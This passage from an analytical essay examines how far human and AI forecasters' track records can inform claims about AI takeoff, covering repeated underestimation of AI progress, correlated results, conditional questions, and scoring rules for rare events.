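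Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he had changed his mind by August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a current Metaculus tournament, including first, though he compares such results to exhibition matches. He thinks AI's main advantage is speed. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis.

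That advantage should shrink on questions about takeoff, because the relevant frequencies don't exist. An AI could read every study of past technologies in minutes, but it would still have to decide which of those technologies resemble AI.

### Why forecasters keep underestimating AI

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI as an anomaly among forecasting subjects. He says that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

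Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability may turn out to be another example. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI had roughly matched that baseline by July 2026. Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, whereas they usually expect slower progress in AI.

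Alexander reports that some experts see no anomaly. One argument for their view is that even well-calibrated forecasters will look bad in some field. Suppose they forecast progress in 20 unrelated fields. The chance that at least one result lands above their 95th percentile is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Anyone who then singles out the most surprising field will find what looks like a special failure. Calibrated forecasters should also see events they gave a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so the Millennium problem proves little by itself.

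Repeated errors in the same field are harder to attribute to chance. The chance that results in a field chosen in advance land above the forecast's 80th percentile three years running is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of this happening in at least one of 20 fields is still only about 15%. But these figures assume that each year's error is independent, and forecasters who keep expecting progress to slow will predict too low every year for the same reason.

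Forecasters probably made the same real mistake several times, as Todd did when he only half trusted the faster pace since 2024. A mistake of this kind is stronger evidence of a problem with a forecaster's assumptions than of a general inability to forecast AI. But people with good scores on elections and football still made it, so a record in other subjects is weak evidence of accuracy about AI.

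Agreement between human and AI forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems. AI systems learn from human writing and often read human forecasts before making their own, so both groups may expect slow progress for the same bad reason.

### Conditional questions

Many claims about takeoff are conditional, such as the claim that if AI automates AI research, progress will keep accelerating. Forecasters find it hard to get feedback on such claims because a conditional forecast can only be scored if its condition comes true.

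Alexander says AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and didn't seem to fully understand the task, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions. The institute was preparing a better test.

A conditional forecast can also be accurate without identifying a cause. If AI companies automate research mainly when progress is already speeding up, faster progress will tend to follow automation even if automation does not contribute to it. A forecaster could score well on the conditional question and still be wrong about the feedback loop.

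The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, so they can measure the true probability of an outcome and the effect of the change. Tetlock and colleagues also recommend simulations, because real history can't be rerun.

The same method could test whether forecasting skill transfers to sudden change. Researchers could score forecasters on the quiet early turns of many games, then check whether the most accurate ones also recognised the games in which one player was about to pull far ahead. If they did not, that would be a serious warning against relying on near-term accuracy to judge takeoff claims, although success in games would not prove that the skill works for AI.

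### Records from a period that is ending

Forecasters can also lose an advantage when the world changes. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, compares forecasters who learned during fairly slow technological change to startups that had adapted to low interest rates. Tetlock and colleagues similarly ask whether their best forecasters were "niche-adapted" to ordinary variation and would be surprised by extreme events.

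A good record of forecasting AI may also fail to carry over to takeoff claims. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters with such records earned their reputations when AI's future depended mainly on technical progress, which they could predict by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs. Politics, economics and culture now matter more, and forecasters have been less accurate about them. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then become agents, but he wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological versions. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

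The division isn't as clean as Nardo suggests, since Kokotajlo also made a correct political prediction when he forecast export controls on chips early. How much the argument matters also depends on the claim. A good technical record bears more directly on whether AI can sustain its own acceleration, which is mostly a technical question. Whether and when a takeoff happens also depends on whether governments or companies slow development.

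Even a track record made up only of technical forecasts comes from years in which people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, past trends in AI progress may change. A forecaster who has been right by extending those trends has shown good judgement about them while they were stable, but hasn't shown an ability to recognise when they will end.

The habit of learning from mistakes might carry over. Sempere quotes a review by Dan Luu, who found that the more accurate predictors of technology understood their subject deeply and tended to learn from their errors, while poor predictors applied a few big ideas to everything. A track record with several well-explained corrections may therefore be more useful than an equally accurate one from someone who has never had to change their method.

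### How little ten related results can show

Forecasts about AI often succeed or fail together, because one better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science at once.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent results. If *n* results have equal variances and each pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

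effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten results with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent results. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, since a hundred would be equivalent to 1.66 independent results and no number could exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67. Ten results with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to 5.3.

If the 2022 tournament's four AI results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. With a correlation of 0.6, they provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent results. Scaling the logarithm of the factor down in proportion, which is only a rough method, reduces the factor to about 4.

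The figure of 0.6 is an assumption. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know how strongly their questions about AI are correlated, so they can't tell how people should respond if several come true together. Forecasters could provide this information by estimating the chance that two events both happen, as well as the chance of each. Someone who gives each of two events a 30% chance and both together 25% expects them to share a cause.

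### Quiet years and a single jump

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to compare because most years provide little evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a large jump in AI progress a 2% chance each year, and another gives it 10%. A year without a jump favours the 2% forecaster by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, while a year with one favours the 10% forecaster by a factor of 10/2, or 5.

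| Quiet years so far | Odds the record gives | Odds if a jump comes the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 to 1 for the 2% forecaster | 3.3 to 1 for the 10% forecaster |
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 for the 2% forecaster | 2.1 to 1 for the 10% forecaster |
| 19 | 5 to 1 for the 2% forecaster | About even |
| 27 | 10 to 1 for the 2% forecaster | 2 to 1 for the 2% forecaster |

If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a discontinuous jump at 2% and another puts it at 10%, it takes about 27 years without a jump for the record to favour the first by 10 to 1. A single jump can offset the evidence from about 19 of those years. AI research is unlikely to stay similar for that long, so the early evidence will probably be out of date before enough has accumulated.

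A short record without a jump can still be strong evidence against very high forecasts, though it does little to separate moderate ones. If a third forecaster gave a jump a 50% chance every year, five years without one would favour the 2% forecaster over that person by 29 to 1.

### The rule that things change slowly

Many good short-term forecasters assume that things will change more slowly than people think. Sempere calls this a good heuristic for short-term questions but a potentially bad one for longer-term questions, especially if forecasters absorb it without knowing where it came from.

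He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years to happen on average, and until it does, anyone who says almost 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. On the logarithmic score, 49 years without a catastrophe give the correct forecaster a penalty of 0.99 points and someone who says 0.1% a penalty of only 0.05. If the catastrophe happens in the 50th year, that year adds 3.9 points to the correct forecaster's penalty and 6.9 to the other's. The correct forecaster then has the lower total, 4.9 points compared with 7.0.

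Tetlock and colleagues found the same pattern in their data on nuclear war. The experts had put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the non-experts had put it at 13%. The researchers scored both groups' 10-year and 25-year forecasts against real history and two imagined alternatives.

| History | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Experts' log score | Non-experts' log score |
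|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The experts gave nuclear war a lower probability, so one such war would have put them behind. The absence of a nuclear war can't show that they were closer to the truth either, because a risk of 5% every year would still have left a 28% chance of 25 years without one. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions.

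The simplest form of the rule has already failed for AI benchmarks. A subtler version says that the rate of progress changes slowly even when progress is fast. It did far better on FrontierMath, where extending the past growth in log odds came close to the September 2026 score. This version would also fail if the rate changed suddenly.

Someone who doubts a sudden takeoff may have an excellent record because they extend trends, and that record would look the same the year before a jump. This is no reason to trust people who predict jumps instead. Most of them will lose points year after year, and if jumps are rare, most of those losses will reflect poor forecasts. To find out whether any forecaster can do better than giving the same probability of a jump every year, scorers would need to check whether that forecaster's probabilities rose before jumps and stayed low otherwise.

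### Whether the rival views made different forecasts

Even a perfect forecasting record can't help anyone choose between views that made the same predictions. Christiano and Yudkowsky found only one question to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and the two groups' expectations for 2030 explained little of their disagreement.

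The two groups in that study disagreed less about very long periods. The worried participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The worried group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. Questions about how quickly AI gains power should therefore distinguish the groups better than questions about whether it eventually will.

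Some questions due in 2030 may help. One in the 2022 tournament is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Experts and superforecasters also don't correspond to the two sides of the takeoff debate. Human-level AI could arrive by 2030 through either steady growth or a jump, so the result would be better evidence about timing than about takeoff.

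Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving near-term records no weight, as sceptics of long-range forecasting might, is justified only for someone who is certain that an abrupt change has made the past completely uninformative. A small weight is easier to defend. If each of the four premises has a two in three chance of holding, independently of the others, there is about a 20% chance that all four hold.

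If the premises have a 20% chance of all holding, and a track record favours one view of takeoff by 10 to 1 when they do and neither view when any of them fails, the record should multiply the odds on that view by roughly 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Someone who started at even odds would move to 74%, and someone who started at 5% would move to about 13%.
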